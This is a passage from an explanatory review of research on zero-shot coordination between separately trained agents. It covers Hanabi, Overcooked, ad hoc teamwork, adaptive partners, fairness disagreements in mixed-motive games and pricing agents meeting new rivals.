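Self-play agents settle on a or b and score 2 with their own partners, but with strangers they score 2 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of 0. Training with a large entropy bonus instead keeps both players close to random. Against a random partner, a and b each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0.33 on average and c earns 1, so c becomes slightly more likely than the others. After training, the developer has each agent always take its most likely action, so every agent plays c and scores 1 with any other.

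Forkel and colleagues proved that when the bonus is large enough, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the game. The proof covers idealised training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. They withdrew an earlier claim about the noisy steps of real training after finding a mistake in its proof.

In two-player Hanabi, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased cross-play between seeds from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play fell from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. The two-player cross-play score beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a version of off-belief learning. The agents trained by ordinary self-play throughout, so self-play need not produce private codes, and some of the very large gaps in earlier experiments may have come from how this coefficient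 was set.

### What developers would have to share

All of these rules depend on other developers adopting them. Without that, agents can score poorly together, as other-play agents did when they scored 4.05 with the colour-hint agent. Differences in code may matter less. Wolski and colleagues concluded that testing other-play across random seeds is a reasonable proxy for testing it across separate implementations.

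The rules also assume that everyone trains on the same game. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues argue in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) that this is unrealistic outside board games. They imagine robots from several manufacturers at an earthquake site, each with its own sensors and model of the task. To train their robots on the same game, the manufacturers would have to share simulator code or agree on every detail of the game.

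One approach treats the developers' disagreement as part of the game. Each agent trains on many versions of a task but sees only a distorted description of each one, and its partner sees a different distortion. The agents must reason about the true version as a Hanabi player reasons about unseen cards, and existing methods such as other-play then apply without modification.

In one test, agents choose among three levers with payoffs drawn at random around 5, and a mismatch carries a 2-point penalty. Each agent sees the payoffs with random errors. The agents play 16 rounds and see each other's choices. Self-play agents did well with their own partners and generally badly with others. Agents trained with one fixed level of error coordinated well with partners that had the same level. But when one agent had better information than the other, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse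 information.

Anwar and colleagues then varied the level of error during training. A pair in which one agent saw the payoffs exactly and the other saw them very poorly now did about as well as two agents with perfect information. This requires more than one round, because the agents cannot pass information to each other in a single round.

Developers still have to agree on the range of possible games and the kinds of error each agent may make. The agents tolerated some mistakes about both, but pairing a broadly trained agent with one trained on a fixed level of error was little better than pairing two of the latter. A developer who doesn't know which firms' agents its own will meet can't count on those firms having prepared in the same way. The researchers call their investigations "quite preliminary", and they tested only small artificial games.

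### What it costs to avoid conventions

Conventions are also useful, and agents that avoid them may perform much worse. In Hanabi the loss is small. Level 1 off-belief agents, which use no conventions, average about 21 points, and the higher levels recover most of the missing points with conventions that every developer can derive.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much Hanabi players rely on conventions. For every card played, they calculated the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then compared the average with the actual failure rate. If the literal information predicts that 40% of plays will fail but only 15% do, the convention gap is 25 percentage points. The gap was 1.57 points for level 1 agents, 21.68 for level 5 agents and 26.16 for people on an online Hanabi site.

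Most of the difference between people and level 5 agents came from one technique, in which a player hints about one card to tell the partner to play another. No level of agent learned to use it much. But the human players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they are hardly strangers. The level 5 agents also still outscored the average human game, 24.16 to 18.52.

Performance can fall much more in other games. In Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, Muglich and colleagues used learned symmetries to raise the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap nearly closed because the agents had become bad at the game. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues similarly found that the entropy bonus closed the gap only when it was so large that agents could no longer learn to play properly.

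They traced the problem in a version of the cat-and-dog game where removing the wall loses 8 points. Removing it is still the best plan for strangers, since it earns 10 − 8 = 2 and giving up earns 1. But it beats giving up only if the guesser correctly names the animal after seeing it more than 95% of the time. A large entropy bonus keeps the guesser too random for that, so the signaller learns to give up.

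People can also start cautiously with a new partner and work out conventions as they go. Players in the two-lever game do a simple version of this when they build on a lucky match. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning cannot introduce conventions during a game, and think doing so will take fundamentally new methods.

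## Third view: agents have practised with too few kinds of partner

According to the third view, agents fail at first meetings because their training partners were too few or too much alike. It holds that a developer working alone can prepare an agent for strangers by having it practise with enough kinds of partner. The training rules in the second view work only if other developers adopt them too.

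Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, measured how much familiarity matters. They trained 30 Hanabi agents, ten seeds for each of three training algorithms, and ran all 900 pairings for 10,000 games each. For each pairing, they calculated how often the agent's training partner would have made the same move as the new partner. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with a correlation between 0.874 and 0.905 depending on the algorithm.

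Making the training partner less predictable helped. When Yu and colleagues replaced a fifth of its moves with random ones late in training, average scores with agents from the other two algorithms rose from 12.39 to 13.25, from 9.97 to 12.14 and from 11.32 to 13.19. Other-play lowered all three averages in the same experiments.

However, the correlation doesn't distinguish between two problems that an unfamiliar partner can cause. The partner may lead the agent into situations the agent has never practised, or it may use a familiar move to mean something different.

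### Joining a team of strangers

The older of two lines of research behind this view is ad hoc teamwork. In 2010 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged other researchers to build an agent that works well with unknown teammates on tasks to which each of them can contribute. They had in mind rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different parts of the world, and old e-commerce programs that nobody can alter any more. They proposed this procedure for comparing two candidates:

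1. Pick a task at random, and a team that can do it to a minimum standard.
2. Remove one member of the team at random.
3. Put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second.
4. Repeat with other tasks and teams, and prefer the candidate with the higher total.

The candidates know the range of possible teammates but not which ones they will get. The teammates don't change, so the newcomer has to adapt.

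Adapting can mean giving up some reward to help a teammate. Stone and colleagues describe a problem in which two agents, a teacher and a learner, take turns playing one of three slot machines. The teacher knows how well each machine pays. The learner cannot use the best machine and always plays whichever of the other two has paid more on average so far. Suppose the best machine pays 10 on average, the second pays 9 with probability 8/9 and otherwise nothing (an average of 8), and the third always pays 2. If the learner has tried the second and third machines once each and got nothing from the second, it will stay with the third. The teacher can play the second machine itself, giving up 2 on average (10 − 8). If the machine pays 9, the average the learner has seen from it rises to 4.5, and the learner switches to it and earns about 6 more per turn.

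Stone and colleagues compare a complete ad hoc teammate to a toolbox, with one tool for each class of teammate and a method for recognising which class is present.

### Recognising a partner's type

Suppose an agent keeps meeting another robot in a corridor and wants to take whichever side the other leaves free. It assumes that the other robot is one of two types. A left type goes left with probability 0.9, a right type goes left with probability 0.1, and the two are equally likely at first. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's starting probability by the probability that this type would have made the observed moves, then divides by the total. The probability that the robot is a left type becomes

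after one left move: (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

after two left moves: (0.5 × 0.81)/(0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.988, or about 0.99

Two meetings are enough for the agent to know which side to take, provided the robot really is one of the two types.

Now suppose the robot chooses its side by tossing a coin. A quarter of the time it will start with two left moves, and the agent will again be 98.8% sure that the robot is a left type. More observation doesn't correct the mistake. Each left move multiplies the odds on the left type by 9 and each right move divides them by 9, so the odds depend only on the difference between the two counts. After 100 coin tosses, the counts differ by at least two in 92% of cases, which leaves the agent at least 98.8% sure of one type or the other. A difference of eight, which is typical, puts the odds at 43 million to one. The agent is wrong because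 Bayes' rule only compares the types with each other, which doesn't show whether either describes the partner well.

Adding a third type that goes left half the time would help with this partner. With three equally likely types, the probability of a left type after two left moves is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01 + 0.25) = 0.76, and after 100 coin tosses the agent would almost certainly settle on the new type. But the agent would also settle on that type for a robot that strictly alternates between left and right, even though it could have predicted the robot's every move.

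Another approach is to change beliefs more slowly. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called PLASTIC, which does this by multiplying the probability of each type by 1 − η(1 − p). Here p is the probability that this type would have made the observed move, and η is a small number that limits how far one move can change the agent's beliefs. With η at 0.5, the probability of a left type would be 0.63 after one left move and 0.75 after two. However, the agent takes longer to recognise a partner it does know.

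PLASTIC has two versions. One learns a model of each past teammate and plans its moves by simulating what that teammate would do. The other learns a separate policy for each past team and uses the policy for whichever team most resembles the current one. Barrett and colleagues tested both versions in a pursuit game and in simulated robot football, with unfamiliar teammates programmed by students and other research groups, so the teammates differed in code and design as well as random seed.

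In principle, an agent could learn to recognise partners without a list of types by training with a large pool of them. But it may instead learn one policy that works passably with all of them. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using a signalling game with 16 rounds. In each round, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. The other guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or passes for 0 points, and then learns the answer. There are 24 codes that give each number its own letter, and a guesser could work out its partner's code within a few rounds. A single agent trained with a small pool of partners adapted well, but it adapted less and less as the pool grew.

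Ni and colleagues instead sort the training partners into groups and train a specialist for each group. When the agent meets a stranger, a neural network predicts the stranger's intentions, such as fetching an onion in a cooking game, and the agent uses the specialist for the group that fits best. To sort the partners, they take two pairs and divide the pairs' total score after swapping partners by their total score before the swap. In the invented grid from the first section, this gives (7 + 7)/(10 + 8) = 0.78 for A and C, 0.32 for A and B, and 0.24 for B and C, so A and C would probably share a specialist. The method did better than a single agent, and its lead grew with the pool. However, the agent must use one of its specialists even when a partner is unlike any of the groups.

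Most of this work involves one newcomer and a fixed team. In open ad hoc teamwork, teammates come and go without notice, so a policy can't rely on a set number of them. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2021) uses a graph neural network, which can take in any number of teammates. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where a developer controls several agents on a team that also has an unknown number of strangers. The developer's agents then have to take account of each other as well. If a football team has no goalkeeper, a newcomer should take the role, but two copies of the same newcomer might both run to the goal.

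### Overcooked

The second line of research concentrates on the agent's training partners, and most of its experiments use Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, based this test on a video game of the same name. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. They can see the whole kitchen. There are five standard layouts, each with its own difficulty:

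- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others.
- In Coordination Ring, both must go round a narrow loop in the same direction or they will collide.
- In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and one has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other.
- In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions around a long counter, but passing them across it is faster.

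Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and trained two models to imitate them, each on half of the recordings. One model was a training partner and the other stood in for a person in tests. Self-play agents did far worse with the stand-in than with their own partners, and so did agents that had trained together in a small population. An agent that had trained with the first human model did much better with the stand-in.

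The researchers then had 60 people each play with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two, though its advantage was smaller than in simulation. It led in three layouts and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the difference by learning to work around the other agents' habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they usually kept to one direction and collided with people until the people gave way.

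### Fictitious Co-Play

Recording people is slow and expensive. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) proposed Fictitious Co-Play, a two-stage method that needs no recordings of people. First, the developer trains 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds and keeps three copies of each: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final score, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners with a range of habits and skill. In the second stage, a new agent learns to play with all of them. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent must adapt to them.

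Strouse and colleagues tested the method in the five Overcooked layouts with partners from outside the training pool and counted how many soups each pair delivered per game.

| Training partners | With a model of human play | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seeds, three stages of training | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 seeds, fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
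| 32 seeds, four network designs, fully trained only | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Differences in skill mattered more than the number of seeds. An agent trained with 12 partners, from four seeds at three stages of training, delivered 8.4 soups when paired with the model of human play, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with 32 experts. Using 32 seeds instead of four raised the score to 10.6, and using 128 raised it only to 10.8.

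In a study with 114 participants, people paired with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups. They also preferred this agent to those trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play. One reason may be that people stand still for much of the game. Self-play agents rarely see a partner do that, but training with half-trained and untrained partners had prepared the Fictitious Co-Play agent for it.

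The partners in a pool like this one vary in habit and skill, but they all try to earn the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) illustrates the resulting weakness in a version of Overcooked with both onions and tomatoes. When a person wants to make tomato soup, a Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Strouse and colleagues themselves warned that complex games might need an unrealistically large pool.

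The size of the partner pool can be a problem even in a simple game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and try to reach four different goals. The agents can divide the goals in 24 ways, and each self-play team learns its own. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored an average of 987 in self-play but 236 in cross-play with agents trained from other seeds.

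Kang and colleagues produce varied partners by penalising them during training for being near certain randomly chosen situations. A partner penalised for going to one goal, for instance, learns to head for another. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself. It earns the game's ordinary rewards and receives no information about what the partners are avoiding. A partner that avoided situations essential to the task, such as picking up a plate in Overcooked, would be useless, so the method chooses each situation with probability proportional to exp(−β × ΔV), where ΔV is how much avoiding it lowers the expected score and β rises from 0 to 1 during training.

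In the four-goal game, this method scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play between ten seeds. So training can prepare agents for all 24 arrangements, at least when the agents all come from the same method. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment but followed the published implementations of the others, which may have exaggerated their method's lead.

Recognising a partner is harder when it is often out of sight. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained an agent to keep estimating where its hidden partner is and what it will do next. They tested it with 12 partners that had different preferences and had taken no part in training. Its average score was 249.0 in an open layout, compared with 165.5 for the best earlier method and 141.6 for Fictitious Co-Play. In a ring-shaped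 layout, it scored 125.8 against 77.3. In Forced Coordination, where all the methods scored between 17 and 26, its lead was well within the margin of error.

### Varying the task instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues had considered another explanation for their results. The model of human play was more erratic than a self-play partner, so training with it may have helped only by exposing the agent to more kinds of situation, and not because it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely because their population-trained agents should have been more robust but still did badly. They suggested testing it by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens.

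Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of experiment in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their method is ordinary self-play, except that the environment changes from one game to the next. They first tried it in a game where two agents score while they stand on different green squares. When the squares are fixed, self-play agents learn which agent goes to which square and fail with agents that learned the opposite. Agents trained with random starting positions and random green squares can't rely on this habit, so they have to watch where their partner is going. In cross-play on the fixed version, which they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931 out of 1. An ideal partner would score 0.955, because it spends three steps at −1 getting to its square and then earns 3 − 1 = 2 on each of the other 97 steps, for a total of 191 out of 200.

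For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 solvable kitchens. They trained six seeds of each method for 3 billion steps. The agents trained on generated kitchens had not trained on the five standard layouts, yet they did better in cross-play on those layouts than agents that had, including Fictitious Co-Play agents. On 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents, each trained in a single kitchen, scored zero.

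Agents trained from different seeds could do well together just because they all learned the same habit, such as always going clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained with different methods, and the agents trained on many kitchens were still the best choice overall.

They then recruited 80 people to play with the agents in the two hardest standard kitchens. The agents trained on many kitchens scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did, but lower than agents trained with E3T, a method that adds random moves to the partner's play and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions. The E3T agents, however, had trained in those two kitchens, which the many-kitchen agents had never seen. People also rated the many-kitchen agents as better partners and collided with them less. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that readily follows its partner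 scores lower when the partner plays badly.

### What Overcooked measures

These agents had practised only with themselves, so their success is some evidence against the idea that training partners are what matter. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that failures in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar situations rather than from clashing conventions. A new partner may follow the same plan but walk a slightly different route or put a plate on another counter, and the agent stops working because it has never seen a plate there.

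They tested this by training ten agents with different random seeds. At intervals, they paired the agents with each other, without letting them learn, and saved every tenth situation that arose. Each agent then went back to training with itself, starting its games from these saved situations. This let it practise in situations that other partners create without learning alongside those partners.

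| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: other seeds | Wider starting points: own partner | Wider starting points: other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

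The first two layouts had almost no gap. A wider range of starting points cut the gap in Forced Coordination from 61 points to 8. It also more than doubled cross-play scores in the other two layouts, but left gaps of 44 points in Counter Circuit and 71 in Coordination Ring, where the gap had been 118. Agents can travel around the ring equally well in either direction, so some of the remaining gap there may come from a real clash of conventions.

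The researchers took the starting points from pairings of the same ten agents that they later tested together. The experiment is therefore more useful for diagnosing the failure than for preparing agents for unknown partners. It also may not separate the two causes perfectly, because an agent that starts halfway through another pair's clockwise circuit can practise going clockwise too.

Two guessing games illustrate the distinction. In the cat-and-dog game from the second view, a light can mean "cat" to one signaller and "dog" to another. Gessler and colleagues changed the game so that the signaller presses one of several buttons, each of which controls two numbered bulbs. An odd bulb always means one animal and an even bulb the other, so the guesser can always work out the answer. But a self-play guesser whose partner used only one button has seen only two of the bulbs and has not learned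 what the others mean. Ten self-play pairs failed with each other's partners, while a guesser trained with a signaller that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all the pairs' signallers.

To tell the causes apart, one can compare three averages over the same set of partners. Let S be what the agent actually scores, B the most that any single policy could average with all of them, and P the average if a tailor-made policy met each partner. Then

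P − S = (P − B) + (B − S)

The first difference, P − B, is the loss from clashing conventions, when no single policy can suit every partner. The second, B − S, is the loss from poor preparation, when a suitable policy exists but the agent hasn't learned it. In both example games, suppose the guesser gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. In the button game, P and B are both 10. A guesser that answers at random when it sees an unfamiliar bulb averages 0 on those bulbs, so the whole loss of 10 is due to poor preparation. In the cat-and-dog game, with half the signallers using each code, P is still 10, but no single policy can average more than 0 by reading the light, so the whole loss is due to clashing conventions. If the game has several rounds and the guesser is told the results, a policy with memory can learn the code, which raises B.

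Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make conventions matter. Each cook sees only nearby squares, and in the new layouts only one of them can see which recipe to make. The table shows self-play scores, then cross-play scores, for the simpler version of each of three kinds of kitchen. In the first, pressing a button reveals the recipe but carries a penalty. In the second, the cooks learn whether a dish was right only after delivering it. In the third, the cook who can't see the recipe has to infer it from the ingredients its partner uses.

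| Training method | Recipe button | Feedback after delivery | Inferring from ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154, −55 | 145, −81 | 172, 36 |
| Wider starting points | 156, −17 | 161, −55 | 170, 112 |
| Other-play | 122, 4 | 121, −3 | 149, 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64, 46 | 35, 6 | 22, 1 |

Training from a wider range of starting points tripled the cross-play score in the third kitchen, but left it below zero in the other two, where self-play agents use private signals such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in the first two kitchens, but its agents cooked poorly even with their own partners. The researchers used a fairly small pool of partners and think a larger one might do better.

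Both causes seem to operate when agents play with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a training method that searches for partners with different conventions. In the paper's study with 25 people, those playing in Coordination Ring followed several conventions. CoMeDi's agents did well both because they had learned more than one of these and because they coped better when people departed from them.

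### Partners that adapt in return

Type inference and partner pools usually assume that the partner's strategy is fixed. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that, for a class of repeated games, no amount of experience guarantees that an agent will learn to cooperate with a partner that is also adapting.

In the first example, trying to identify the partner's type ruins the cooperation. Alice has two actions and Bob has three. Alice earns 2 if they both play the first action or both play the second, 0 if one plays the first and the other the second, and 1 whenever Bob plays the third. One type of Bob plays the first action until Alice fails to match it, then plays the third forever. The other type does the same with the second action. Alice could average 2 with either type if she knew which one she had, but if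 her first move is wrong, Bob switches permanently to the third action. The best she can do is choose at random and stick with her choice, which earns her 1.5 on average.

Bob's refusal to forgive is unreasonable, so the theorem assumes a more forgiving partner. Whatever has happened so far, if Alice commits to one action for good, her long-run average must settle at a value that depends only on that action. Loftin and Oliehoek call such a partner open-ended. In the game they use for the proof, each player picks one of N actions, and Alice earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The game never ends, and Alice knows the rewards and needs to learn only about Bob. Her regret is

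regret = average from the best fixed action − average from her learning method

The theorem holds for N of at least 3. Whatever learning method Alice uses, some open-ended Bob gives her a regret of at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, this is close to 0.32 per round out of a possible 1, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

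The proof constructs a different Bob to defeat each kind of learner. If Alice always settles on one action eventually, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled, then matches only the action she was least likely to settle on. With ten actions, she had at most a 10% chance of settling on that one, and otherwise she matches Bob's random choices a tenth of the time. If Alice instead keeps trying new actions for ever, Bob predicts how long she will stay with each one and plays at random until just after that. If she had stayed a little longer with any of them, he would have matched her from then on, but she almost never stays long enough to find out. For learners that may either settle or keep exploring, the general bound combines the two arguments.

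This is a worst case, since Bob knows Alice's learning method and uses it against her. But ordinary partners can cause a milder form of the same difficulty. Fictitious play, a classic learning rule, chooses the best reply to everything the other player has done so far. If Bob learns this way and Alice has made one choice 1,000 times, he won't follow her to another until she has made that one about 1,000 times too. The longer they have played, the longer she must persist before she can tell whether a change is worthwhile. Existing methods guarantee good results only if that delay has a limit or grows slowly enough, and fictitious play meets neither condition.

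The theorem also allows partners that no computer could run. If Alice keeps exploring forever, Bob can be an ordinary program that simulates her, but if she might either settle or keep exploring, the simulation may never finish. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether some program could learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner that is also a program. They suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts only when it has reason to expect a benefit, which would rule out a Bob who plays at random just to keep Alice uncertain.

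## Fourth view: agents clash because their goals or ideas of fairness differ

In most of the experiments so far, the agents earned a single shared score, so whatever helped one also helped the other. According to the fourth view, separately deployed agents rarely share a goal like this. Each agent usually works for a different person or firm, whose interests partly agree and partly conflict with those of the others. Researchers call this a mixed-motive setting.

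Agents can fail because they are selfish, but also when every developer wants a fair result. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this second problem normative disagreement. It arises when developers train their agents on incompatible principles for choosing among outcomes that would benefit everyone. Stastny and colleagues have in mind two companies that each train a negotiating system and release it without consulting the other.

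### A game with two fair outcomes

Suppose the agents of two delivery firms must exchange parcels at one of two depots and can't message each other. The north depot suits the first firm much better, and the south depot suits both equally. If the agents go to different depots, neither firm gains anything. The table lists the first firm's payoff before the second's, using numbers from an example by Stastny and colleagues.

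| | Second goes north | Second goes south |
|---|---|---|
| First goes north | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First goes south | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Different principles of fairness recommend different choices:

- Make the total as large as possible. North gives 4 + 1 = 5 and south gives 2 + 2 = 4, so both agents should go north.
- Do the best for whoever gets less. The lower payoff is 1 in the north and 2 in the south, so both should go south.
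- Make the product of the payoffs as large as possible, a rule that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Each depot gives a product of 4. If the agents follow a coin toss that both can see, they average 3 and 1.5, and the product is 4.5, the highest possible.

All of these principles are impartial, meaning that swapping the firms' names would not change the verdict.

Suppose the first firm trained its agent to seek the largest total and the second trained its agent to help whoever gets less. The first agent goes north, the second goes south, and both firms get nothing. Each firm might suspect the other of greed, since each agent chose the depot that suited its owner. But if the firms had swapped principles, the first agent would have gone south and the second north, each to the depot that suited the other firm, and both firms would still have got nothing.

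Guessing what the other agent will do may not help. If the second agent goes north with probability q, the first earns 4q on average by going north and 2(1 − q) by going south, so north is better whenever q is above 1/3. If the first agent goes north with probability p, the second earns p on average by going north and 2(1 − p) by going south, so south is better whenever p is below 2/3. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to go either way, each will therefore choose the depot it prefers, the first going north and the second south.

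Impartiality settles some disputes. If one agreement gives the two parties 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, the second has a smaller total, a smaller minimum and more inequality, so no impartial principle ranks it higher. If the depots give the firms 3 and 2 in the north and 2 and 3 in the south, a shared coin toss gives each firm 2.5 on average, which is acceptable under every impartial principle. Normative disagreement is a danger in lopsided games like the one in the table.

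### Agents trained to cooperate

Stastny and colleagues tested agents trained with two existing methods designed to produce cooperation. With the first, LOLA, an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. The second is a form of tit for tat. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of joint success, and when its partner stops cooperating, it temporarily switches to a policy that punishes the partner.

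Two of the games had only one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. Agents from separate training runs typically cooperated in both games.

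The other two were bargaining games. One was a repeated version of the game in the table above. Separately trained agents did slightly worse than in self-play when they followed the same principle of fairness, and much worse when they followed different ones. All the agents had the same code and training method. Agents with the same principle differed only in their random seed, while those with different principles also had different training objectives.

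LOLA agents had no built-in principle of fairness, but in the repeated game some training runs still settled on one agreement and some on the other. Agents from different runs then failed when paired. As in the lever game, each run had arrived at its own convention by chance, but here each side also had a stake in which convention they followed.

The second bargaining game was a variant of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at a time. One is a shared coin, which the players can collect only by stepping on it together and which is worth more to one of them. The other belongs to one player, who can collect it alone. The players get the highest combined reward by always taking the shared coin. A more equal arrangement lets the player who gains less from the shared coin sometimes take its own coin without punishment.

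The table shows cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents. One of the two principles is to maximise the total, and the other is to maximise the total minus a penalty for inequality. A score of 0 is complete failure, and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the principles.

| | Second: total | Second: equality | Second: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
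| First: equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First: accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

An equality agent and a total-maximising agent scored 0.12 together in one seating and 0.92 in the other, where the seating determines which agent has the worse deal. Stastny and colleagues observed that agents sometimes mistook a partner's different but impartial principle for cheating and punished it. The seating probably matters because an equality agent with the worse deal will sometimes take its own coin, which provokes the total-maximising agent. A total-maximising agent with the worse deal keeps taking the shared coin, so its partner has nothing to punish.

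To remedy this, the researchers propose using the agents that accept either principle. Such an agent starts with one principle from a list. If its partner seems to be following another principle on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes the partner only for behaviour that fits no principle on the list. Making just one of the two agents flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. In the repeated depot game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principle in common.

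However, a stubborn agent can exploit a flexible one. If the first firm's agent accepts either depot and the second firm's agent accepts only the south, both will use the south, and the first firm will get 2 instead of 4. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the other builds a flexible one. If both build stubborn agents, the agents will again fail to agree on a depot.

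Stastny and colleagues also worked out a limit on what stubborn agents can earn. Suppose the depot game repeats, and each agreement is a Nash equilibrium, so neither agent can gain by departing from it alone. If the first agent plays its part in the north agreement while the second plays its part in the south agreement, the first can't average more than 2, which is what it would average under the south agreement. Otherwise, it could gain by departing from the south agreement alone, which the equilibrium rules out. By the same reasoning, the second can't average more than 1. Each does no better than if it had accepted the other's depot, and it may do much worse.

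These results come from small two-player games, not from larger collections of social situations for testing agents, such as Melting Pot and Concordia. Stastny and colleagues also assumed that each agent knows its partner's rewards. In a real negotiation, a firm has reasons to hide or misstate what it wants, which would make it harder for an agent to tell whether its partner has a different idea of fairness or is just trying to get more.

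### Pricing agents that met new rivals

Firms in the same market are a common example of a mixed-motive setting. They compete for customers, but they would all earn more if they kept prices high. Customers benefit when this cooperation fails, but the failure is still useful evidence about whether agents can carry cooperation over to new partners.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two firms with competing products. In each round, each firm's agent chose one of 20 prices after seeing both prices from the round before. Its reward was the firm's profit, (price − cost) × sales. The researchers measured cooperation between the firms with this index:

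collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit)/(highest joint profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the firms earn at the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The index is 0.8 if competitive profit is 10, the highest joint profit is 20, and the firms earn 18.

Agents that trained together reached an index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the firms' costs. They also learned to protect the high price. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut the other, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The agents needed more than 2 million rounds on average to settle into this behavior. A firm could hardly run that much trial and error on real customers, so it would have to train its agent in simulation and then release it among rivals it had not trained with.

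The researchers imitated this by freezing the agents and pairing each with one from another training run. The paired agents had the same costs, code and training method, and differed only in their seed. The index fell to about zero, the competitive level, and stayed there however long the agents played.

Eschenbaum and colleagues put together two agents that had each learned to charge the same high price with a different partner. Prices could then settle into several patterns, none of which was that high price. The agents failed because their original pairs had learned different ways to protect it. In one pair, prices returned to the high level after any disturbance, while in the other, some disturbances left prices stuck at a different level.

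They also paired agents with rivals whose costs differed from those of the rivals they had trained against. The index fell by 72% on average. This was a smaller drop than when only the seed differed, mainly because the firm with lower costs earned high profits. When the agents could keep learning, the index eventually returned to a fairly high level, but this again took too many rounds to be practical.

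Simpler agents coped better with new rivals. When each agent could see only its own last price, the index was virtually the same as in training, though it was high only for some levels of cost. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that firms could sustain collusion when their agents first meet by agreeing on the agents' general design, even if each firm then trained its own. Researchers on zero-shot coordination similarly assume that developers can agree on a training method.

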